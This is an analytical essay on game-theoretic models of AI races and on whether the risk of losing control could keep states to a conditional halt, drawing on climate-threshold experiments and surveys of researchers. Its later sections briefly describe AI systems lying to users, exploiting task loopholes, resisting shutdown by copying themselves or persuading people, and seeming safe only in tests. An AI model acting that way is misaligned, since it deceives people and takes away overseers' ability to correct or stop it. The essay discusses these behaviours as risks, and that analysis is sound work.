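Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes their model. Each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0, which guarantees a disaster, and 1, which rules one out. Safety slows a competitor down, and the one with the highest capability minus safety builds the system. A disaster leaves everybody with nothing. Enmity describes how bad a competitor considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster, and at its maximum the two are equally bad.

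In that model, then, nothing is worse than losing to a hated rival. A competitor that expects to lose has no reason to fear a disaster, and the reply has little force. Roussel and colleagues keep much of the design but allow a catastrophe to be far worse than defeat. They use five quantities:

- Δ is the gap in capability between the two states, with 0 meaning that they are equal.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead counts.
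- w is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − w, so when w is 1 the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on the same scale.
- s is the probability that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk, based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% thought disasters of this magnitude were at least 10% likely. An older one put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%, while median estimates for human extinction are often around 5%. It is better to treat 15% as an illustration, because it matches none of these figures and the respondents were judging how AI would turn out overall, not the risk that one government would run by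 racing.

Each state has a cooperation threshold for C, above which it will pause if its rival pauses, and a unilateral threshold, above which it will pause even if its rival races. In the formulas for these thresholds, r is the rival's chance of winning when both states choose the same policy, b = (1 − s)/σ measures the speed a state gains by neglecting safety, and e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718).

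Cooperation threshold: C = w/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−b)) × r − 1

Unilateral threshold: C = sw/(1 − s) × (e^b − 1) × r − 1

For two equal states (Δ = 0, so r = 0.5), with w = 1 and σ = 0.1, the cooperation threshold is about 1.6, so mutual restraint is stable once a state considers the catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. The unilateral threshold is about 8.9.

The difference between the two comes from the odds. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Since 15% of those victories end in catastrophe, the total risk rises from zero to about 12%. If the rival is already racing, the total risk is 15% when the state joins in and about 12% when it pauses, because the pausing state might still win with a safe system. By pausing, the state removes less than three percentage points of risk and gives up most of its chance of victory.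 It would accept that only if it thought the catastrophe extremely bad. Even so, the danger still affects the state's choice here, whereas it drops out completely in the models of Papenhausen and of Abraham and colleagues.

When the gap between the states is Δ = 0.2, the laggard has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but a 38% chance if it races while the leader pauses. Its cooperation threshold therefore rises to about 3.6 and its unilateral threshold to about 16.4. The leader would probably win anyway, so it has less reason to take risks. Its cooperation threshold is below zero, so it will pause alongside a pausing laggard even if all it would lose in a catastrophe is the victory. Its unilateral threshold is about 1.4.

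Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to distinguish four "worlds" by which outcomes are stable in each. The table shows the values of C that produce each world in the two cases just described.

| World | Stable outcome | Equal states | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
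| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Trust is the stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does. It covers a wide range when the states are equal and disappears at a gap of 0.2, where the leader either races along with the laggard or pauses whatever the laggard does. A moderate lead therefore helps restraint if both states take the catastrophe very seriously, because the laggard need not fear that the leader will race. If they take it less seriously, the laggard can take advantage of the leader's caution by racing.

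A smaller prize or greater uncertainty lowers the thresholds. For equal states, reducing w from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cooperation threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 has nearly the same effect. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and conclude that confidence encourages racing. If so, the event that triggers a conditional halt would also make the halt harder to keep, since it shows everyone that the technology works. However, the formulas do not quite capture uncertainty about whether anyone can build it, because one of the two states always wins and σ affects only which one.

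A more serious obstacle to finding a break-even risk with this model is that the cooperation threshold rises too little as the assumed risk falls. Lowering the risk from 15% to 5% should make racing much more tempting, but it raises the threshold only from 1.6 to about 2.9. At a risk close to zero, the threshold is still only about 4, so a catastrophe just over four times as bad as victory is good would deter a state from running an almost negligible risk of it. This is because neglecting safety is the only way to gain speed in the model. A state that takes hardly any risk is hardly any faster than one that pauses, so it has almost nothing to gain by racing. Under a real halt, a defector would gain most of its speed advantage simply by continuing after its rival had stopped.

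### When the rival is already racing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) challenges the third premise most directly. In the paper, two states are about to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes most or all of its value. If the AGI goes wrong, both states are ruined. Tan argues that this danger, however large, cancels out when each state decides whether to go first, because it falls equally on the state that leads and the one that follows.

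Suppose that developing AGI costs 10, that it has an 80% chance of being safe, that the follower gets no share of its value, and that each state loses 100 if it ends in ruin. A state that leads expects 80% of the value of AGI, minus 10 for development and 20 for the danger. A state that follows bears the same expected loss of 20, so a state does better by leading whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5. But deploying AGI yields an overall profit only if AGI is worth more than 37.5. Between these values lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a state deploys AGI although it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. If each state would lose 1,000 instead, the upper limit rises to 262.5 but the lower limit stays at 12.5, so the greater danger widens the region without deterring anyone.

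The arithmetic is sound, and the earlier models already contain the same effect in the case where the rival defects. Tan adds the assumption that the rival normally defects. Tan contrasts the paper on this point with the work of Abraham and colleagues, who study countries choosing before a race begins, while Tan studies a race in which the opponent accelerates by default.

If the rival is keeping the halt, a state that waits does not face the 20% danger, because nobody deploys anything. Waiting yields 0, so the state should defect only if AGI is worth more than 37.5, and that threshold does rise with the cost of ruin. Ignoring development costs, this is Papenhausen's break-even point written in terms of the prize instead of the risk. Given Tan's result, the reply still holds for a state that is sure of its rival, but fails completely for one that thinks the halt has already collapsed. A conditional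 halt has to move states from the second situation to the first, since they will probably have been racing up to the day of the trigger.

In Tan's model, the rival deploys AGI whatever the state does. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the rival can react, and a developer that stops knows its rival will see it stop. Once the risk is high enough, the rival does better to stop too, because it no longer has to fear being overtaken. Both developers can foresee this, so if they observe each other perfectly, neither continues past the point at which it would stop if its rival had already stopped for good. If they learn of each other's decisions only after a long delay, racing until disaster strikes can again be an equilibrium.

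A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety. In this model, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. When the risk is intermediate, "pacing", or keeping roughly level with safety, is also an equilibrium, and when the risk is high, it is the only one.

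Fudenberg and Koh also show when mutual pacing becomes better for both firms than mutual racing. Suppose that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profits by 30%, that the same development by its rival lowers them by 20%, and that safety advances half as fast as capability can. Each firm gains a net 10% a year if both race, and 5% if both slow down to the speed of safety. Pacing therefore gives up 5% a year, so it is worthwhile if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 5% a year. This threshold is modest because the rival's development cancels most of each firm's gain. A state that cheated while its rival paced would gain 30% a year from its own development and lose only 10% to its rival's. Its net gain would be 20% a year instead of 5%, at least until the rival responded. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their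 most advanced capabilities.

Tan suggests sharing the value of AGI. In the numerical case above, giving the follower 40% of it raises the point at which going first becomes worthwhile from 12.5 to 62.5, and as the share approaches half, the incentive to go first disappears. Narrowing the difference between A and B has the same effect in Abraham and colleagues' model, as does reducing w in Roussel and colleagues' model. A halt is therefore easier to maintain if the parties also agree on how to divide the benefits of AI developed later. However, a state that broke the halt and won would be in a strong position to ignore that agreement.

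### What counts as restraint

The thresholds in these models are not directly comparable because the models define restraint differently. Papenhausen measures victory and ruin from a world in which nobody builds anything, and at a 15% risk the formula requires ruin to be 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. Roussel and colleagues' figure of 1.6 at the same risk is measured from total defeat. On their scale, total defeat is 0, victory is 1 and catastrophe is −1.6. Two equal states that both pause expect 0.5 each, since one of them will still win. Compared with pausing, victory is therefore a gain of 0.5 and catastrophe a loss of 2.1, which is 4.2 times as large. The table compares the models on this basis.

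| Model | What a restrained state does | If both are restrained | Ruin relative to victory needed at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papenhausen | Builds nothing | Nothing changes | 5.7 times |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states | "Pauses", with maximum safety | One state still wins, safely | 4.2 times |
| Abraham and colleagues, case above | Develops AGI carefully | One country gets AGI, with no shared cost | 2.7 times |

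The ratio is lowest in Abraham and colleagues' model because a country that accelerates only raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a racing state raises its chance to 82%. In Papenhausen's, the defector is certain to be first because no one else is building.

Papenhausen's model most closely resembles a lasting halt. If both sides keep the halt, neither gets superintelligence, and a state that secretly breaks it has no rival in the race. Neither Abraham and colleagues nor Roussel and colleagues model that kind of cheating, because in both of their models the technology arrives even when everyone behaves well. Their lower thresholds are good evidence that two states might agree to develop AI carefully, but they overstate a state's willingness to give it up. None of the three models lets the two governments hold different beliefs about the risk.

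Even Papenhausen's figure may be too favourable to the reply, because a lone defector has less need to hurry. If moving more slowly cut the chance of losing control from 15% to 5%, ruin would have to be 19 times as bad as victory is good, instead of 5.7 times, for the state to do better by complying.

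## How much risk breaking the halt adds

A state that complies with the halt still faces some loss-of-control risk, because its rival may be training in secret, a country outside the agreement may be training openly, or the system that triggered the halt may still be running somewhere. Any risk that the state faces whether it complies or defects gives it no reason to prefer either course. The relevant figure is the added risk, which is the loss-of-control risk the state faces if it defects minus the risk it faces if it complies. Suppose two states would each face a 15% risk if they defected. If the first would face no risk by complying and the second would face 10%, the added risk is 15 percentage points for the first and 5 for the second.

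The basic break-even formula is W/(W + D), where W is the value of victory and D is the size of the loss if control fails. It assumes that a complying state faces no risk.

### A rival that may be cheating

The added risk can even be negative. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. China's system would then either escape control or leave the United States at China's mercy, and the US government considers these outcomes equally bad. Building cuts its estimated chance of the worst outcome from 20% to 10%, so it would build even if it saw no benefit in winning.

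The result is different for humanity as a whole. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the chance of a catastrophe that threatens human survival is 2% if the United States holds back and 10% if it builds. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind" with an atomic test. They do not expect governments to reason like Compton, and their case for cooperation does not depend on it.

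The example depends heavily on treating Chinese domination as no better than extinction. If the US government thought domination was only half as bad as extinction, and was sure that China would keep control of its system, a 20% chance of domination would be as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, and the prize would be the only reason left to build.

To put the fear of a cheating rival into the break-even formula, let q be the probability that the rival builds superintelligence while the state complies. Suppose, as in the example, that the rival's success is as bad as loss of control and that defecting forestalls it. A complying state then loses qD on average. A defecting state gains W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, where p is its own risk of losing control. The two choices are equally good when

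p = (W + qD) / (W + D).

The table applies this to a state for which ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good.

| Chance that the rival builds (q) | Break-even risk | Added risk at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| 5% | 14.5% | 9.5 points |
| 20% | 28% | 8 points |
| 50% | 55% | 5 points |

A state that sees a 20% chance that its rival will cheat will accept a 28% risk of losing control, nearly three times what it would accept if it trusted its rival. It accepts a larger total because complying with the halt is also dangerous when the rival might cheat. Its attitude to risk has not changed, and it still refuses to add more than 8 percentage points by breaking the halt.

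Defection may not completely prevent the rival from getting there first. If it only cut the rival's chance from 20% to 10%, the break-even risk would be 20% instead of 28%. A state whose rival has a long head start therefore has less to gain from defecting than the formula suggests.

Inspections can reduce q, and Katzke and Futerman argue that they need not be perfect. In Papenhausen's game, they are good enough to make complying the better choice if they leave a state at least (1 − p)W / pD confident that its rival is complying. This threshold is the expected gain from defecting alone divided by the expected loss. If ruin is again nine times as bad as victory is good, the state needs to be 90% confident at an 11% risk of losing control, 44% confident at a 20% risk, and 11% confident at a 50% risk.

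The more dangerous the technology, the less the inspectors have to prove. But they always have to prove something, because a state with no confidence in its rival will break the halt unless loss of control is certain. If the risk is below 10%, even complete confidence won't stop a state from breaking the halt, so the treaty also needs penalties.

Verification is also difficult, for a reason Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Coe and Vaynman. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm compliance, but if they see too much, they may learn military secrets, and a state may prefer an arms race to that. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that a superintelligence project avoids this problem, since it would need huge data centres that rivals can observe from outside and easily tell apart from most civilian ones. They concede that this could change if developers could spread training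 across many sites or needed far less computation. Their argument is also weaker for a conditional halt, because the data centres would already exist and have legitimate work to do when the halt began. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips are computing, which they cannot do from satellite pictures.

False suspicion also adds risk. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states that trade safety against performance, and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Their journal article also cites earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability, which raises the risk. A state that learns it is far behind may instead give up the race, which lowers the risk.

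### A defector working alone and in secret

If the rival is keeping the halt, q is zero and the added risk is the defector's own chance of losing control. That chance may be lower than in an open race, because a lone defector has less need to hurry and can do more control research.

More time and effort on safety could greatly reduce the risk. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under a plan with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. A state with a break-even risk of 10% would be justified in defecting at 7% but not at 75%. A lone defector might have the ten years but would not have the cooperation, so its risk is probably above 7%.

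Secrecy raises the risk. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that in a secret project only a few dozen people would be responsible for making the latest systems trustworthy and for finding out whether they are. A similarly small group of leaders would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would hesitate to consult outside experts, who might leak information. The essay predicts that the most likely result is a misaligned system that its owners believe is aligned. It argues that openness would bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to the problem.

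The essay is about companies hiding their progress from the public, but its argument applies at least as well to a government hiding its progress from treaty inspectors. Such a government could not publish its safety research or ask foreign scientists to check it. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security, such as cutting computers off from outside networks and constantly monitoring staff, may deter the best researchers.

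A small project may also do less damage. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests that if a state secretly continues research it has promised to stop, its experiments might be safer than open ones because it has to keep them small. This is plausible for accidents whose harm grows with the number of users, but less reassuring for a system that copies itself out of the laboratory, since one copy may be enough to do the damage.

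Whether isolation makes a defector safer depends a good deal on the inspectors. A government that can hide a whole laboratory for years avoids the haste of a race, so only secrecy adds to its risk. One that expects inspectors within months has to work both secretly and quickly. Good verification therefore weakens the incentive to defect in two ways. It makes complying less risky, because the rival is less likely to be cheating, and it makes defecting more risky. But if a state defects anyway, its project will be more dangerous for the whole world.

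### One small step at a time

A government may move toward superintelligence through a series of smaller decisions rather than a single decision to build it. It may decide to finish one training run and, some months later, to start another. Each decision may look reasonable even if the whole project does not.

Suppose victory is worth 100 and ruin would be a loss of 900, so the break-even risk for the whole project is 10%. The project has ten steps, each with a 2% risk of ruin, for a total risk of about 18%, so the state should refuse. Each step also fails the test on its own, because it contributes only a tenth of the gain, and for a gain of 10 the break-even risk is about 1.1%. An official who defended each step by pointing out that 2% is far below 10% would be comparing the risk of one step with the gain from all ten.

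Fair shares do not always prevent the mistake. Suppose the loss from ruin is only 100, equal to the value of victory, and each of the ten steps carries an 8% risk. One step has an expected gain of 9.2 and an expected loss of 8, so it looks worthwhile. But all ten together carry a 57% risk, above the break-even risk of 50%, and leave the state 13 worse off on average.

The single-step calculation goes wrong because ruin also destroys what the state gained from earlier steps. By the third step, the state can lose 20 in new gains as well as the original 100, so its expected loss is 9.6, and it should have stopped after the second. This effect is large only if the gain from victory is nearly as great as the loss from ruin. When the loss is nine times the gain, as in the first example, the break-even risk per step for a single step differs from that for the whole project by only a twentieth of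 a percentage point. A government that fears ruin that much and counts its gains and losses honestly will therefore take little more risk than the whole project justifies.

If the prize comes only at the end, no single step earns a share of it. In the earlier example of ten steps with a 2% risk each, where ruin is a loss of 900 and victory a gain of 100, the state should not set out to finish the project. But suppose it takes the first five steps for some smaller benefit, such as better code-breaking, and survives them. The remaining five carry a combined risk of 9.6%, just below the break-even risk, and the state would still gain the whole prize by finishing. It should now finish, although the technology has become no safer. Inspectors therefore do more good by catching a cheating state at the first step than at the sixth, when the danger to itself no longer gives it enough reason to stop.

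This trap requires the state to know roughly how far away the prize is. In Stafford and Trager's model, nobody knows this, and each new discovery is as likely as the last to be the decisive one. A state that has survived five steps still expects to need as many more as it did at the start, so having survived them gives it no new reason to go on.

### A danger point that nobody can locate

In these examples, each step has a known risk. A government might instead believe that control fails beyond some level of capability, but not know what that level is. Economists have studied a similar problem in climate negotiations, where countries want to avoid a tipping point but don't know exactly where it is.

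In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten, without being told that it was about the climate. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer chips than a certain threshold, every member lost a large sum. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but they were free to ignore both.

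| Threshold | Loss for each member | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when the students were uncertain about the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. Of the students who knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. Most of those who didn't know it contributed less than they had pledged, even though they had proposed higher targets for the group. If governments behave similarly, they can keep a halt without knowing how bad a loss of control would be, but they need a fairly good idea of where the danger begins.

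Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. 500 students again played in groups of ten, with thresholds that varied over narrower or wider ranges around 150. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 10 chips, and the group is close to the top of that range, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only 75 cents, so a selfish player will not buy it. The chip is worth less than its price once the range is wider than 15.8 chips.

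The students behaved much as this predicts. With a threshold of exactly 150, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. With a range from 145 to 155, four groups bought enough chips to be certain of avoiding it, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range from 140 to 160, every group failed, and groups did no better with wider ranges. The results for the narrowest and widest conditions match those in the 2012 paper, so the two papers may share some data.

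A conditional halt begins with a warning that arrives only after years of competition. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested warnings of this kind with 240 people at an Australian university. In groups of six, each player began with $40 and could pay up to $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, the players lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, though some of these learned a narrower range halfway through.

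| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| $84 to $156 after the warning | 40% |
| $108 to $132 after the warning | 70% |

Players who received the precise warning contributed significantly more than those who received none. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference in success rates could be due to chance. Even after the precise warning, only a fifth of the groups paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe. For an AI halt, this suggests that a trigger works better if evaluators can show that danger is close, not just possible. Current tests for dangerous capabilities probably resemble the vague warning more than the precise one.

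It is less clear how much this applies to two rival states. The number of players does not appear in the condition for the dividing line, so two players would face the same temptation as ten. The temptation depends on how large the loss is compared with what a player gives up by holding back. The students stood to lose about 16 times the net cost of an expensive chip. If ruin would be a loss of 900 and one more step of development is worth 10, a state stands to lose 90 times the value of a step. If the danger point might lie anywhere in the next 50 steps, the next step carries a 2% risk and an expected loss of 18, which is more than the step is worth, so the state should stop. It should go on only if the danger point might lie anywhere in a range of more than 90 steps. A state that greatly fears ruin can therefore keep a halt under far more uncertainty than the students could.

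With only two AI powers, each can also be sure that its own restraint is necessary. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes a similar point about large emitters such as China and the United States. If one of them is confident that enough others will cut emissions, it has a selfish reason to cut its own, because its cuts will prevent the catastrophe.

But in the game, students who bought extra chips could make up for those who bought too few, whereas one state's restraint, however great, cannot undo a loss of control in the other's laboratory. Even with a known threshold, two groups in the 2012 experiment failed because a single member contributed far less than promised, and in a halt between two states, one such member would be half the group.

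### A pact between a leader and a laggard

A defector keeps most of the benefits of its research but shares the danger with everyone else, and it has no selfish reason to consider their losses. In Papenhausen's game, the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so a successful defection produces no combined gain for the two states, and a failed one ruins both. Any risk is therefore too high for the two states combined, but the defector will accept any risk below its own break-even point.

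Stafford and Trager model a race with this imbalance. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery but may cause a failure that harms both states equally. At some unknown point, a discovery will turn out to be transformative AI. The first state to reach it gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

The states can avoid a race by making a pact. The laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery it has already tested each time it makes a new one. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing. The pact halts only the laggard's research. The leader's failures endanger the laggard whether or not it complies, so the risk the laggard adds for itself by breaking the pact comes from its own experiments.

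Whether the pact holds depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If ordinary AI research brings small enough benefits, a laggard that is far behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without receiving anything in return. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". If the benefits are larger and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the pact may hold only when the gap is moderate. In one of their numerical examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, and a leader three or more ahead prefers to stop sharing, so both keep the pact only at a gap of two. When Stafford and Trager make losing the race less harmful in this example, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to keep sharing to avoid one.

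Paying the laggard money can fail where sharing technology works. A paid laggard falls further behind until the leader has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this will not sign. A laggard that receives technology stays close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the agreement. Stafford and Trager compare their pact with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. They acknowledge evidence that such help made some states more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Shared AI could be even riskier if the same general system can do both civilian and military work.

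The model also allows the laggard to do research that the leader cannot detect unless it causes a failure. The laggard still keeps the pact for some parameter values, for instance when transformative AI is probably far away or when failures are very likely or very harmful. Once a conditional halt has begun, transformative AI may look close, so the danger of its own experiments would have to be the main deterrent for a laggard that can hide its work.

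## What decision-makers believe about controllability

The danger of losing control deters a government only if the government believes in it. Suppose two governments have equally dangerous AI systems, and both value victory at 10 and ruin at −90. One believes it has a 3% chance of losing control of its system, so by breaking the halt it expects to gain 9.7 and lose 2.7. The expected loss is little more than a quarter of the expected gain, so the government is still strongly tempted to break the halt. The other believes the chance is 30%. It expects to gain 7 and lose 27, so it keeps the halt.

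Laboratory leaders and officials have their own estimates, but they probably take most of their arguments from researchers, who disagree about whether anyone can control AI far more capable than people.

### Three views of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, holds that nobody can control superhuman AI with present methods. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and think it would probably lead to human extinction. They want a halt to last until researchers have "justified confidence" that development can safely resume, which could take decades.

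MIRI's case rests partly on developers' failure to solve easier problems. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers tried to prevent, and that the models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' best efforts. Much harder problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, so engineers might not get their usual chance to learn from one.

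The point about recovery is stronger than the point about today's faults, because it holds however well current models behave. A model that lies about having finished a task is evidence that training is unreliable, but not that a more capable model would try to seize power. Scher and colleagues do not claim to have fully defended their view, and their reasons for thinking that success is "far from guaranteed" support a sizeable risk better than near certainty. A sizeable risk is enough to deter a state that considers ruin nine times as bad as victory is good, since its break-even risk is 10%.

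Other researchers see control as an ordinary engineering problem. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 0.01%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports this estimate and pairs it with a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". The argument is that nobody wants a system that disobeys, so developers look for faults in each version and correct them before they build the next. Engineers made aircraft and power stations much safer in this way. If a system misbehaves anyway, on this view, its owner can switch it off.

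Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could just pull the plug on a superintelligence. Being switched off would defeat almost any goal, so the system would have a strong incentive to prevent it, perhaps by copying itself or persuading people to leave it running. Both camps can accept that today's models have faults, but they disagree about whether serious failures of control will appear while systems are still weak enough to correct. Ordinary engineering should work if they do, and MIRI is probably right if they don't.

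A middle position is that the risk is uncertain but more work could reduce it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledges that opinions on the probability vary, but argues that some loss-of-control scenarios are hard to dismiss, and that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats the severity as uncertain too. Computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, so losing control of an AI need not be catastrophic, and researchers have described the routes to catastrophe only in general terms.

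*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that the dispute continues because nobody can have decisive evidence until sufficiently capable systems exist. It adds that most current alignment techniques will probably work only up to a certain level of capability. The middle position fits the available evidence best, but a government that accepts it still has to choose a specific risk estimate. Greenblatt's estimates range from 7% with ten years of cooperative safety work to 75% with almost none, so they fall on both sides of a 10% break-even risk.

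### What researchers estimate

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals took part. Nearly all of them estimated the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that somebody builds them. Each person also received a random one of three questions about extinction. The first was how likely future AI progress was to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The second was how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. The third was the same as the first, but with a limit of 100 years.

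| Outcome | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The typical answer is below a 10% break-even risk on three of the questions and exactly at it on the one about control. This is odd because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, and naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, a government could reword the question to get an answer on whichever side of the break-even risk it prefers.

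Whether a government breaks the halt could depend on which average it uses. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the general question about extinction. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high answers. A government would break the halt if it used the median, which represents the typical researcher's estimate, but keep it if it used the mean, which gives every researcher's estimate equal weight.

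Only 15% of those invited took part, so critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to answer. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same median of 5%. These facts make it unlikely that campaigners produced the result, but they do not show that the respondents are good forecasters, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

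The questions also differ from the one a defector faces, which is how risky it would be to build superintelligence. The three about extinction don't assume that anyone will build it. If a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will, and that all the extinction risk comes from superintelligence, an answer of 5% implies a 10% risk from building it.

Grace and colleagues asked separately about the problem that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, and 57% of respondents considered it harder than other problems in AI. The rest thought it no harder, which is close to the ordinary-engineering view.

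Other groups give a much wider range of answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that included superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives a figure from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* polled an audience at Harvard University before the speakers began. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers Grace and colleagues' general question.

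| Who | Outcome | Estimate | Compared with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Below |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | Below |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or nearly so by 2100 | About 3% | Below |
| Language models, November 2026 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | Equal |
| Harvard audience | AI causes extinction or disempowerment | About 50% | Above |

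The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so its answer is weak evidence of what anyone else believes. The language models were trained on human writing, which may well include the survey, so their answers are not independent evidence. Almost all of them gave loss of control as the most likely cause. An official who asks a chatbot for advice may therefore get an answer that sits exactly at the break-even point.

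There is little newer evidence from researchers. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI and concluded that existential risk was not the main concern. That is compatible with Grace and colleagues' results, because somebody can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about false information, which 86% of respondents to Grace's survey said deserved substantial or extreme concern.

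Individual experts disagree even more than these groups do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Similarly, Grace and colleagues' respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. Learning about the problem may make people worry, or worried people may choose to learn about it. Either way, a government that consults machine-learning experts in general will probably hear a lower number than one that consults safety specialists.

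Other prominent researchers give estimates between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's, but above 10%. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio, whom they call the most cited living scientist, as saying in 2023 that there was a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". That is twice the 10% break-even risk for a state that considers ruin nine times as bad as victory is good. However, "catastrophic" may include outcomes less severe than extinction.

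### How new evidence could change beliefs

Optimists and pessimists can read the same result differently. Suppose a model stops misbehaving in a test after developers train it with a new method. An optimist can say that the methods are improving, while a pessimist can answer that the model may have become safer only in situations like those in the test.

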